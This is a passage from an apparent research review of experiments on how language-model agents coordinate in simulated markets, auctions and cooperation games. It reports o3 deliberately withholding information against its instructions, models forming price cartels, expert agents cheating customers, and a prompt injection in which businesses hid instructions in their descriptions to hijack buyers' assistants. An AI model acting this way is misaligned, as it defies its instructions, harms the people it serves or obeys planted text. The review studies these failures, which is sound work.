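The researchers decided much more than the auction rules. They started the mathematics group with a planner, an executor and a verifier, roles that already imply most of a workflow. In the scientific task, they prevented agents with the same role from acting twice in a row and let only certain agents give the final answer. The system itself sets the newcomers' bids, chooses which agents to copy and reruns tasks after bankruptcies. Chloe Huangyuan Su, one of the researchers, hopes that future agents will propose changes to the rules, but for now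 people design them.

The reward also comes from outside the market. In mathematics, somebody has to know the right answer to reward it, and in data transfer, a simulator scores each program. The market then divides this reliable reward among the agents that helped to earn it. In an ordinary economy, customers supply the reward by paying for what they want, so no one needs to mark the result as correct.

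The agents also have little private knowledge for prices to combine. They share one model, and in the scientific task they all read the same workspace to decide whether to wake up. They differ mainly in the actions they may take and the instructions in their prompts. *Economy of Minds* therefore tests whether a market can coordinate agents that can each take only certain actions, more than whether it can use scattered knowledge.

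Finally, the agents can't bargain because their bids are fixed. In the rebuilt version of Smith's market, by contrast, the language-model traders held out for one more cent. The researchers also tried letting the language model choose the bids, and found that fixed ones worked best. Fixing bids makes sense when one developer controls the whole group, but agents with separate owners would have their own reasons to choose what they bid.

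## Do AI agents coordinate when no auction is provided?

In simulations so far, language-model agents have rarely created the rules they needed to trade well, and they usually did better once researchers supplied some. The designer of a double auction decides in advance who may make offers, how a bid and an ask become a trade, and what the traders pay with. Smith's hypothesis assumes such rules exist. Hayek went further and wrote that people had stumbled upon the price system without understanding it. If that is right, agents might also find it without being given rules.

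### Barter and money

The economist Imas and the essayist Krishnan looked for coordination without an auction in a simulated barter economy. Each language-model agent starts with its own good and wants a different one. It may take one action per round and succeeds if it ends up with the good it wants.

Suppose an apple farmer wants chickens, the chicken farmer wants a toothbrush, and the toothbrush's owner wants apples. No two of them can both get what they want by swapping with each other. All three could still succeed if the apple farmer swapped apples for the toothbrush and then swapped the toothbrush for chickens, but somebody has to notice this. The problem gets worse in larger groups. If eight agents each want one of the other seven goods at random, the owner of the good an agent wants has only a one in seven chance of wanting that agent's good.

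Two agents managed to trade, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50%. Imas and Krishnan then added a central planner, which helped only slightly. They see this as the problem with planning that Hayek described, but the result seems to support him less than they suggest. When they later gave the agents an exchange, everyone got the good they wanted, so an arrangement that satisfied everyone must have existed. A planner who saw all the goods and wants could have announced that arrangement. The weak result therefore probably reflects how this planner worked more than a lack of knowledge.

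In the next experiment, agents could give one another IOUs. These could have become money if agents had accepted them in order to pass them on. The models could explain in conversation why this would be sensible, but no group started doing it, and trade hardly improved.

The exchange took bids and offers in a common currency, and with it the success rate rose to 100%. The number of messages grew only in proportion to the number of agents, because each agent dealt with the exchange instead of with every possible partner. But prices never changed in the run with eight agents, so those agents benefited from having money and a place to trade without getting any information from price changes.

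Imas and Krishnan don't name the models or say how many runs they did. Their test of whether agents invent money was also hard, since people had far longer to come up with it. The results show that knowing what money is for doesn't guarantee that a group of agents will start using it, but agents might still do so with more time or different prompts.

### Flooded inboxes

In a follow-up, *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, Krishnan and Imas simulated customers looking for contractors. Each customer had a hidden set of weights on six attributes of a contractor, which a platform had to infer. The platform inferred them more accurately when a language model read the customer's own description than when the customer filled in a standard form. Most of the benefit came from the model's reading of the description, and its follow-up questions added little. This is encouraging given Hayek's worry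 that people's particular circumstances get lost in statistics, because a description can contain details that a form has no box for.

Once every customer had an agent that could write to contractors, contractors received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. The comparison is presumably with the same market before everyone had an agent.

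These figures imply that contractors also answered fewer requests in total. They answered 48 of every 100 original requests, but only 10 of the 500 that replaced them. If contractors had kept answering as many requests as before, the response rate would have fallen only to about 10%. Krishnan and Imas mention that replying takes computing power, but they don't explain why contractors replied less. They also don't make clear whether the agents chose to send so many messages or the simulation made them.

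The congestion is an externality, since sending one more request takes an agent almost no effort but uses attention that the contractor could have given to somebody else. Krishnan and Imas added an exchange and money so that customers could show how strongly they wanted a particular contractor, and this recovered most of the lost welfare. They call it a vindication of Hayek, but the agents didn't invent the price, and a simple limit on messages might also have relieved the congestion. Krishnan and Imas don't report testing such a limit. They mention using GPT to read some of the descriptions, but again give no exact model or number of runs, so the 88% is best read as the result of one set of assumptions.

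Other evidence makes congestion more believable. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an analysis of how agents might change markets, also predicts congestion as messages become easier to send. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit from a system with fixed capacity. They didn't reduce overload, and often did worse than coin flips would have. Outside simulations, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* lists 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions of AI causing a surge in demand for a public service, mostly because language models make text easy to produce.

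### Taking the first offer

Most shopping involves no auction. A customer finds a few businesses, asks some questions and picks one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, simulates this with an assistant agent for each customer and a service agent for each business. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The assistants search, ask about prices and amenities, receive offers and pay for one. The researchers made up the customers' wishes and the businesses' menus and prices.

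A customer gains only if she gets everything she asked for, which is then worth twice the average price of the items to her. Suppose she wants a dish that costs $10 on average, in a restaurant with live music. If her assistant finds both for $9, she gains $11. If it buys the dish for $8 at a restaurant without music, she loses the $8. The assistant therefore has to ask about the music as well as compare prices.

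Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times with models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. They compared the customers' total gains with the best possible total and with the totals from three simpler ways of choosing. Under ideal search, where each assistant started with the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total.

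Under more realistic search, the assistants wrote their own queries and got results in pages of ten. The leading companies' models still did better than choosing at random, or choosing the cheapest, among businesses with the right menu. Neither method depends on amenities, though, so they are not hard to beat. The assistants did no better than choosing at random among businesses that met all of a customer's requirements.

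When the list of results grew from three to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed. Gemini contacted all of them but didn't do better as a result.

Bansal and colleagues also found that assistants strongly favoured the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, assistants accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. The researchers report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, and warn that businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell.

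Accepting the first offer hurts customers only if later offers are better. A related test of whether assistants prefer businesses at the top of a list used three identical businesses. If the test of whether they prefer early offers did too, customers lost nothing when their assistants accepted the first one. The losses from longer lists of results are better evidence of harm. Bansal and colleagues suspect that assistants with more results wrote to more unsuitable businesses, then accepted a poor offer because it came early.

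In the double auctions, language-model traders missed good deals because they held out for one more cent, but here they hardly waited at all. Such agents can evidently wait too long or act too quickly depending on the rules, so a rule that corrects one mistake may encourage the other. A marketplace could, for example, remove the reward for speed by holding back all offers until a deadline and then showing them together.

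### A town where prices hardly moved

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 language-model agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of the Nepalese city of Pokhara. The agents work shifts and buy food, and some own businesses and can set prices and wages. The simulation has 762 businesses with 3,981 menu items between them, and it accounts for every rupee. Regmi and colleagues analysed 91 runs, 73 with Qwen3.8-27B and 18 with gpt-oss-20b. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks.

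The table compares runs in which few tourists arrived with runs in which many did, to show how the town responded to demand. The figures are averages over eight or nine runs of each kind, all with the Qwen model.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists arriving per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Businesses with any trade | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
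| Total business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

Revenue was more than four times as high in the town with many tourists as in the town with few, but wages were almost the same, and owners changed the prices of about 13 menu items instead of 11. The differences in wages and price changes are not statistically significant. Wages equaled 20% of revenue in the town with many tourists and 90% in the town with few.

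Hayek's tin users don't know about the shortage and can respond to it only because the price of tin changes. If a café fills up with tourists and its owner doesn't change menu prices or wages, a worker across town who can't see the crowd gets no sign that the café needs help, and a resident has no reason to free up a table by eating elsewhere.

But it isn't clear that there was a shortage for higher prices to signal. If tourists had been using up food that residents wanted, residents should have failed to buy it more often when there were more tourists. About 13% of residents' attempts to buy something failed, whether there were few tourists or many. The town may have had plenty of spare capacity, in which case serving more customers at the old price was reasonable.

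Two weeks is also a short time for prices to adjust. Real restaurants don't change their menus every two weeks, and Regmi and colleagues had no human town for comparison. They ran some simulations for 12 weeks and one for 26, but with an ordinary number of tourists, so these don't show whether prices would eventually have adjusted to high demand.

The owners rarely considered changing prices. Agents used the tool for setting prices about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that menu prices were sticky partly by design, and suggest that reminding owners they can raise wages might be enough to change the result, but they didn't test this. The experiment shows that owners who can change prices may not do so. It doesn't show whether they would set prices badly if they did.

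Money given directly to residents didn't circulate much either. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still had 97% of it 13 days later. They spent 3% or 4%, depending on the measure, whereas estimates for human households are typically between 20% and 50%. People might not spend that much in 13 days, but agents who keep their money give businesses even less reason to change their prices.

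### A price war

Sellers in another simulation were very willing to change their prices. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five firms run by language models sell the same good for a simulated year. Each unit costs a firm $1, and staying open costs $2 a day. About 30 customers arrive each day. Each customer looks at the prices of one, three or five firms and buys from the cheapest.

Karten and colleagues ran each combination of settings three times, so each result covers 15 firms. When customers compared three firms, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 10 of the 15 run by GPT-5.4. Firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then charged more than three times cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and they charged a little under twice cost.

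As a remedy, Karten and colleagues instructed some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their competitors did. When all five Gemini firms had this instruction, only one in 15 went bankrupt. But when customers could compare all five firms, more than 65% went bankrupt with every model, even if every firm had the instruction. The researchers conclude that showing customers more prices intensifies the undercutting.

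Part of this result may come from the market's setup. If every customer sees every price, the cheapest firm makes all the sales, even if its price is only a cent lower. Each day, the others still pay $2 and a 5% tax on their cash. A firm that starts with $500 and sells nothing runs out of money in about 51 days. Four of the five firms could therefore fail without any firm selling below cost.

Bankruptcies are also a poor measure of waste here, because one firm could supply everybody more cheaply than five by paying the daily $2 only once. The harm is to customers, who end up paying a monopolist more than three times the cost.

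### Repairs that customers can't check

Even a well-chosen price does little for a buyer who can't tell what she is paying for. A car owner may not know whether she needed an expensive repair, or whether the mechanic did it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated this problem with four experts and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1.

Each customer has a small or a big problem with equal probability, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems. An expensive one costs 6 and solves either kind. A solution is worth 10 to the customer, and she gets 1.6 if she stays away. If experts always gave the right treatment, each visit would cost them 4 and create a surplus of 6 on average.

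Erlei and Meub first ran 50 single-round markets under each set of rules. Without any special rules, experts given no particular goal charged 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. They planned to give every customer the cheap treatment but charge for the expensive one. A customer would have paid 8 for a 50% chance of getting 10, an expected loss of 3. Sensibly, no customer went to an expert. In theory, competition should have brought the price down to 3, at which going to a dishonest expert is slightly better than staying away.

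When experts were made liable, so that they had to solve the problem, trade recovered and all the customers took part. Experts now charged 8 for either treatment, so a customer could count on a gain of 2, which is more than 1.6. Experts whose prompts didn't tell them to care about others still overcharged when they could, but this affects only how the two sides share the surplus. They also kept prices well above the 5 that theory predicts under competition.

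Letting customers verify which treatment they had received worked less well, because they didn't work out from the prices whether an expert had a reason to cheat. They seem to have noticed only how high the prices were. Experts instructed to maximise their own profit charged 5 and 9. They would earn 3 from either treatment, so they had no reason to choose the wrong one, and customers treated honestly would gain 3 on average, but no customers came. Experts with no stated goal charged 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable. Every customer came, although they could expect to gain only 1.

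Erlei and Meub also ran 15 markets of 16 rounds under each of several sets of rules, none of which included liability. Prices fell and most customers took part, but experts who weren't told to care about others kept cheating. They compare these markets with an earlier experiment in which people played almost the same game. Verification raised efficiency from 13% to 34% among people, but lowered it from 47% to 9% among agents with no stated goal.

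That comparison may not be reliable. If experts give every customer the cheap treatment, the whole market can earn at most 12 per round on average. The agents in the unregulated markets reportedly gave the cheap treatment for 99.8% of big problems, yet earned 14.6 per round. The result for liability doesn't have this problem, because it follows directly from the rule and from every customer taking part.

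### Fake sellers

When buyers can't judge quality, they usually rely on sellers' reputations, but sellers' agents can undermine this by changing names. The second market in Agent Bazaar has 12 sellers and 12 buyers of used cars. One dishonest operator controls some of the sellers and advertises bad cars as good ones. Buyers see up to five listings at a time, along with each seller's share of positive reviews. When that share falls below 30% for one of the operator's identities, the operator replaces the identity with a new one that starts at 80%.

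Karten and colleagues ran this market three times for each setting, with Gemini 3 Flash as the sellers and each of three models as the buyers. The operator received less than 5% of all revenue with three fake sellers out of 12, and 10% to 17% with nine. Buyers thus avoided most of the bad cars, but they made offers less often, about six per round instead of ten. Part of that drop may have occurred because there were fewer honest sellers.

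The fake sellers' ratings fell to between 40% and 50%, while honest sellers' ratings stayed nearly perfect. Buyers could have avoided much of the fraud by insisting on a high rating, but they didn't do so consistently. With six fake sellers, instructing Gemini buyers to compare each price with the claimed quality and the seller's rating cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30%. It also brought the buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. Making new identities expensive or requiring proof of who owns them would address the cause more directly, but Karten and colleagues didn't test either.

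In Magentic Marketplace, a dishonest business could do even better by putting fake instructions in its description that told buyers' assistants to choose it or avoid its competitors. With GPT-4o and two of the small open models, this often diverted all payments to the dishonest business, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

### What somebody has to know to enforce a rule

The rules that helped require different amounts of knowledge, which matters for Hayek's argument. An exchange, like any double auction, needs only the bids and offers that agents send it.

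Liability requires someone who can tell afterwards whether the expert solved the problem. This is easy in a simulation, where the software records which treatment each customer needed. Erlei and Meub point out that it is often impossible in real markets to prove that an expert was dishonest or negligent. A court needs some of the knowledge that the customer lacked, but only about the disputes that reach it.

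A firm can keep its price above cost using only what it knows about itself, but it has an incentive not to, since it loses customers when others undercut it. In Agent Bazaar, the researchers wrote the instruction to price above cost into the firms' prompts. Rival owners would have to agree to do this, and an agreement not to undercut one another is hard to distinguish from the price-fixing that some language-model sellers attempted in double auctions.

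In nearly all of these experiments, the agents had no way to propose a rule or agree to be bound by one. The IOUs in the barter economy were the closest to an exception. Researchers could test this more directly by letting agents vote, before they trade, on whether to charge for messages, make experts liable or set up an exchange. They could then record which rules the agents choose and whether the agents change them after a bad round.

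## Do more capable agents coordinate better?

A more capable agent is better at finding gains from trade, but it is also better at judging how hard it can bargain, and hard bargaining sometimes prevents a deal that would have benefited both sides. With one buyer and one seller, we can calculate the size of this loss. It is harder to tell which effect is larger for language models, partly because researchers have given them different goals, or none.

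### One buyer and one seller

Suppose a buyer's value and a seller's cost are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and each knows only their own number. The buyer submits a bid and the seller submits an ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

If both are honest, they trade whenever her value exceeds his cost, which happens half the time. A gap of size *d* between value and cost has probability density 1 − *d*, so the average surplus, counting zero when they don't trade, is

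∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

But honesty isn't in their interest. If the buyer bids slightly less than her value, she pays a lower price whenever she still gets the good, and the only deals she loses are ones that would have earned her almost nothing. In 1983 the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson described an equilibrium in which every trader with a chance of a deal follows a simple formula:

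bid = (2/3) × value + 1/12

ask = (2/3) × cost + 1/4

A buyer with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.62 and a seller with a cost of 0.6 asks 0.65, so they don't trade, although both could have gained. The formulas imply that the bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. Starting the same integral at 1/4 instead of 0 gives an average surplus of 9/64, about 84% of the maximum. The share of meetings that end in a deal falls from 50% to 28%, but the lost deals are the least valuable.

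The table also includes the case where only the buyer bargains strategically. Her best bid against an honest seller is two thirds of her value.

| | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Share of maximum surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |
| Only the buyer strategic | 0.111 | 0.037 | 89% |
| Both strategic | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84% |

A buyer who bargains strategically instead of honestly earns a third more, while an honest seller loses more than half of his profit. Each owner therefore has a reason to want a shrewder agent, but when both agents bargain strategically, both earn less than an honest pair.

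Changing the rules can't remove the loss. Also in 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rules can make self-interested traders complete every worthwhile deal if both are free to walk away and no outsider adds money. The theorem applies whenever value and cost can each fall anywhere in a range and the two ranges overlap, so the traders can't be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. In the example above, no such rules can achieve more than 84% of the possible gains on average.

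An outsider could solve the problem by subsidizing trades. If the buyer pays only the seller's ask and the seller receives the buyer's full bid, both do best by being honest, as in a Vickrey auction. But the outsider has to pay the difference between bid and ask on every deal, which on average costs 1/6, as much as the entire surplus.

Better reasoning doesn't help either, because the theorem already assumes the traders reason perfectly. Worse reasoning might help, since two of Gode and Sunder's random bidders, who never trade at a loss, would eventually complete every worthwhile deal if they could keep making offers for free.

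### Reasoning and free-riding

Much of the evidence on language models comes from games in which a player can profit at the group's expense. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses one that economists call a public goods game. Four players start with 100 points each and decide whether to put them into a shared pot, which the game doubles and divides equally among all four. A player who contributes 100 points therefore gets only 50 back, while the other three receive 150 between them. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 100.

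Li and Shirado compared models from four developers with counterparts that reason at length before answering. Each model played a single round 100 times.

| Developer | Models | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 |

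The models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning, so a test on GPT-4o alone is more convincing. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o write out 15 reasoning steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%.

Groups of four also played ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. These totals seem to count only the gains from contributing, which can't exceed 4,000 for the whole group. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. Shrewdness likewise helped whichever of the buyer and seller above had it, but reduced their total.

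Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied a longer game in which players could also reward and punish one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, each copy chose whether to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, compared with 13.7 for GPT-4o and 18.7 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3.

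Earnings are harder to interpret than contributions. Full cooperation would have earned each player 52 tokens per round, and universal free-riding 40. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which don't reason at length, earned 48 and 41. The reasoning models o1-preview and o3-mini, the latter on its low setting, earned between 43 and 44. OpenAI lets users set how much o3-mini reasons. With each higher setting, its average contribution rose, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, but its earnings fell, from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0. Punishment probably explains why earnings fell as contributions rose, since each token a player spends on punishing removes three from the target. The researchers ran the highest setting only once, so this pattern may not hold up.

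Reasoning can greatly reduce cooperation, but it doesn't always, even in later models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Two of the models appeared both with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% to 40% of the time in both versions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it.

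Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told the models what to aim for in their prompts. A model that keeps its points may have correctly worked out that this earns it the most points. We therefore learn more from these experiments about what models do by default than about how well they can coordinate. The results of self-interest also depend on the rules. Self-interested offers can lead to an efficient outcome in a double auction, but in a one-round public goods game each player does best by keeping their points, so the group loses the gains from cooperating.

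### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told their agents to maximise the whole system's revenue and ensured that agents lost nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed which agents held each piece. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked, and the sender kept a copy. A simple program completed 204 tasks on average by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting finished work immediately.

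| Model | Tasks completed, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% |
| o3-mini | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% |
| o3 | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% |

OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini but completed only a third as many tasks. Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between the number of tasks models completed and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and concluded that capability doesn't predict cooperation. But they tested only eight models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the results can't show that capability makes no difference in general.

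To find out what went wrong, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the program's total, so it could evidently request information and submit work. When the software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15%. o3 seems to have held information back deliberately. About 39% of its private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". It had no reason to bargain, since it lost nothing by sharing and had instructions to help the group.

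The same test is harder to interpret for o3-mini. Its performance fell from 50% to 17% when it had to answer automated requests, which Yadav and colleagues classify as a failure to cooperate. But in the original version, o3-mini sent about 95 truthful answers for every 100 requests. The automated requests may have overwhelmed it, or it may share more readily when it is also asking for something.

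Small changes to the instructions or incentives had large effects. When the prompt spelled out the best policy (request what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once), o3 completed 83% more tasks. A bonus for each piece it shared, worth a tenth of the reward for a task, nearly tripled the number of tasks it completed. Even with the bonus, o3 completed only about half as many tasks as the simple program, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many without a bonus.

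### Size, generation and developer

Affonso's larger sample gives evidence on both sides. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over successive generations, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both series presumably became more capable, so capability alone can't explain the opposite trends. Affonso finds that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning or generation does.

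Larger models from the same developer tended to cooperate more. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the smaller models played against one another as well as against fixed strategies, while most of the larger ones played only against fixed strategies. How often a model cooperates depends heavily on its opponent. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5% of the time after its opponent had defected. The choice of opponents can't explain the whole gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini, however, because GPT-5 Mini rarely cooperated even with opponents that had just cooperated.

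Foresight can also lead a selfish agent to cooperate, as long as the rules leave later rounds in which its opponent could retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

Capability may make less difference when players mostly need to match each other's choices. In Affonso's coordination games category, every model's rate was between 62% and 85%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the category also includes matching pennies, in which one player wins by mismatching.

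The best evidence that capability helps comes from simulations of shared resources. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, agents draw on a common resource such as a fishery and must limit their use to make it last. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, smaller models often exhausted the resource despite good intentions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a successor in which five agents write rules as short programs, vote on them and live under them for up to 12 rounds. When fish were plentiful, groups that could make rules had a 75% chance of lasting to the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% for groups that couldn't, but the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

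In the harshest version, the lake eventually supplied 28 fish per round and each agent needed seven, so it could feed only four of the five. Rehm tested eight models in 40 runs. Groups survived without starvation in one run in standard mode and in 11 with extended reasoning. In all 11, they did it by expelling members, which doesn't count as starvation. The average number of survivors rose only from 0.45 to 0.82 out of a possible four, so most groups still did very badly.

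Giving the group a treasury of 100 fish at the start, without extended reasoning, also led to 11 successes. In ten of those, all five agents survived. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the fish, but they no longer had to decide whom to expel. A better starting position produced as many successes as better reasoning did, with far fewer agents lost.

The price wars in Agent Bazaar were another kind of coordination failure, and larger models didn't reliably do better there either. Karten and colleagues scored 20 models from 0 to 1 on a combination of stable prices, resistance to fake sellers, firms' survival and profit. Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, which each have 405 billion parameters, scored 0.72 and 0.18, while the far smaller Mistral 7B scored 0.57. A model with 9 billion parameters rose from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest score of all, after training on the simulated markets. But the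 score depends heavily on firms staying in business, and keeping five firms open isn't always efficient.

### Coordinating against customers

Agents can also coordinate at the expense of others. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run competing businesses in Vending-Bench Arena. Karten and colleagues report that leading models there independently formed de facto price cartels and exploited monopolies, the opposite of the price wars in Agent Bazaar. To keep prices up, a seller must foresee that rivals will respond to a price cut with their own, so more capable sellers should be better at it. But cartels among leading models don't establish this unless weaker models are worse at keeping prices up in the same market.

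A cartel may or may not reduce the total surplus. In the eight-trader market, the two sellers with the lowest costs earn 5 between them at a price of 6.50. If sellers could hold the price just below 8 and keep out the seller whose cost is 7, those two would earn almost 8. The same two buyers would still each get a unit, so efficiency would be 100%. If the sellers charged 9 instead, only one buyer would remain and the surplus would fall from 10 to 7. Researchers therefore can't tell from efficiency alone whether capable sellers are exploiting buyers, and they also need to report how the two sides divide the gains.

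There is little evidence from ordinary trading. GPT-5.4 mini outperformed GPT-5.4 in the rebuilt version of Smith's market. Struski and colleagues cite a similar finding from Wang, Xu and Zhang's *Large Language Models as Simulated Human Investors* (2025), that larger models trade less like people. But that isn't necessarily worse, since people inflate bubbles that some language models avoid.

### Separating ability from goals

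To vary capability, some of these experiments add reasoning to one model, some compare a large model with a small one, and others compare model generations or developers. The agents' goals also differ. The traders in the rebuilt version of Smith's market had to maximise their own profit, Yadav's agents had to maximise the group's revenue, and the public goods players were given no goal. If o1 contributes little and GPT-4o contributes a lot, either o1 understands the game better or the two models are pursuing different goals.

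Adding one sentence to a prompt can change what an agent seems to want. In a separate test, Rehm asked models to vote on a fixed law that would remove a member of the group, and varied a short note in the prompt. Support for the agent's own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on the note. Affonso had also planned to vary the stated goal, but didn't do so at scale.

The market with one buyer and one seller would allow a cleaner test, because theory predicts a different result for each goal the agents might be given. Researchers could tell each agent to maximise its own profit, tell both to maximise the pair's total surplus, or give them no goal. They would draw new values and costs for each pair. They could run the same model with little and with extensive reasoning, and repeat the comparison with large and small models from one developer.

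Under the shared goal, agents can realise the full surplus by making honest offers. If stronger agents come closer to 100% than weaker ones, capability helps them find gains from trade. Under the selfish goal, agents who bargain perfectly can realise at most 84% of the surplus. If stronger agents do worse than weaker ones under this goal but not under the shared one, strategic bargaining is the likely cause. Testing agents with no stated goal would show whether they behave more like the shared-goal agents or the selfish ones by default.

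Selfish agents can bargain well and still realise less than 84% of the surplus, because some equilibria are less efficient. For example, if both sides refuse to trade at any price other than 1/2, they realise 75% of the surplus, and neither side can do better by changing only its own offers. Researchers should therefore also compare each agent's offers with those that would have earned it the most against the partners it met.

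Several other conditions would have to stay the same. One is how many past rounds the agents can see. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b cooperated 99% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when it saw one past round but 25% when it saw 80, while Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated. Another is the size of the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff by the same number changes how often models cooperate, though it shouldn't affect a rational player. A third is the agents' power over one another. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four equal agents kept a shared pool of money close to full, but groups with unequal power exhausted it sooner and more often.

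The test should also pair strong agents with weak ones. If a strong buyer earns about 0.11 per meeting against a weak seller but only 0.07 against a strong one, much of a better agent's advantage comes at its partner's expense.

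## Do more agents coordinate better than fewer?

Adding traders to a double auction should make it more efficient, because each trader then has less to gain from hard bargaining. Extra agents are less certain to help a group that has to agree on an answer or divide up a task, because language models tend to make the same mistakes and the group spends part of its effort coordinating its members.

### Hard bargaining in a crowd

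In the market described in the previous section, one buyer and one seller lose about 16% of the potential gains even when both bargain as well as possible. In *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) studied the same problem with *m* buyers and *m* sellers. Every trader submits one offer, and the market sets a price that equates the demand and supply in those offers. They proved that how much traders misreport their values or costs shrinks at least as fast as 1/*m*, and that the share of the potential gains lost shrinks at least as fast as 1/*m*².

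A trader gains from misreporting only if her own offer affects the price, which becomes less likely as the market grows. The share of possible gains lost falls with the square of the number of traders because the missed trades become both rarer and less valuable. Suppose there are 100 traders on each side, with values and costs between 0 and 1, and everyone misreports by about 0.01. A buyer misses a worthwhile trade only if her value is within about 0.01 of the price. About one buyer in 100 is that close, and the missed trade would have been worth only about 0.01.

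If the 16% loss shrank exactly as 1/*m*², it would be 4% with two traders on each side and 0.16% with ten. The theorem gives only the rate, so the true figures will differ somewhat, but a market doesn't need to be very large for the loss from strategic bidding to be small.

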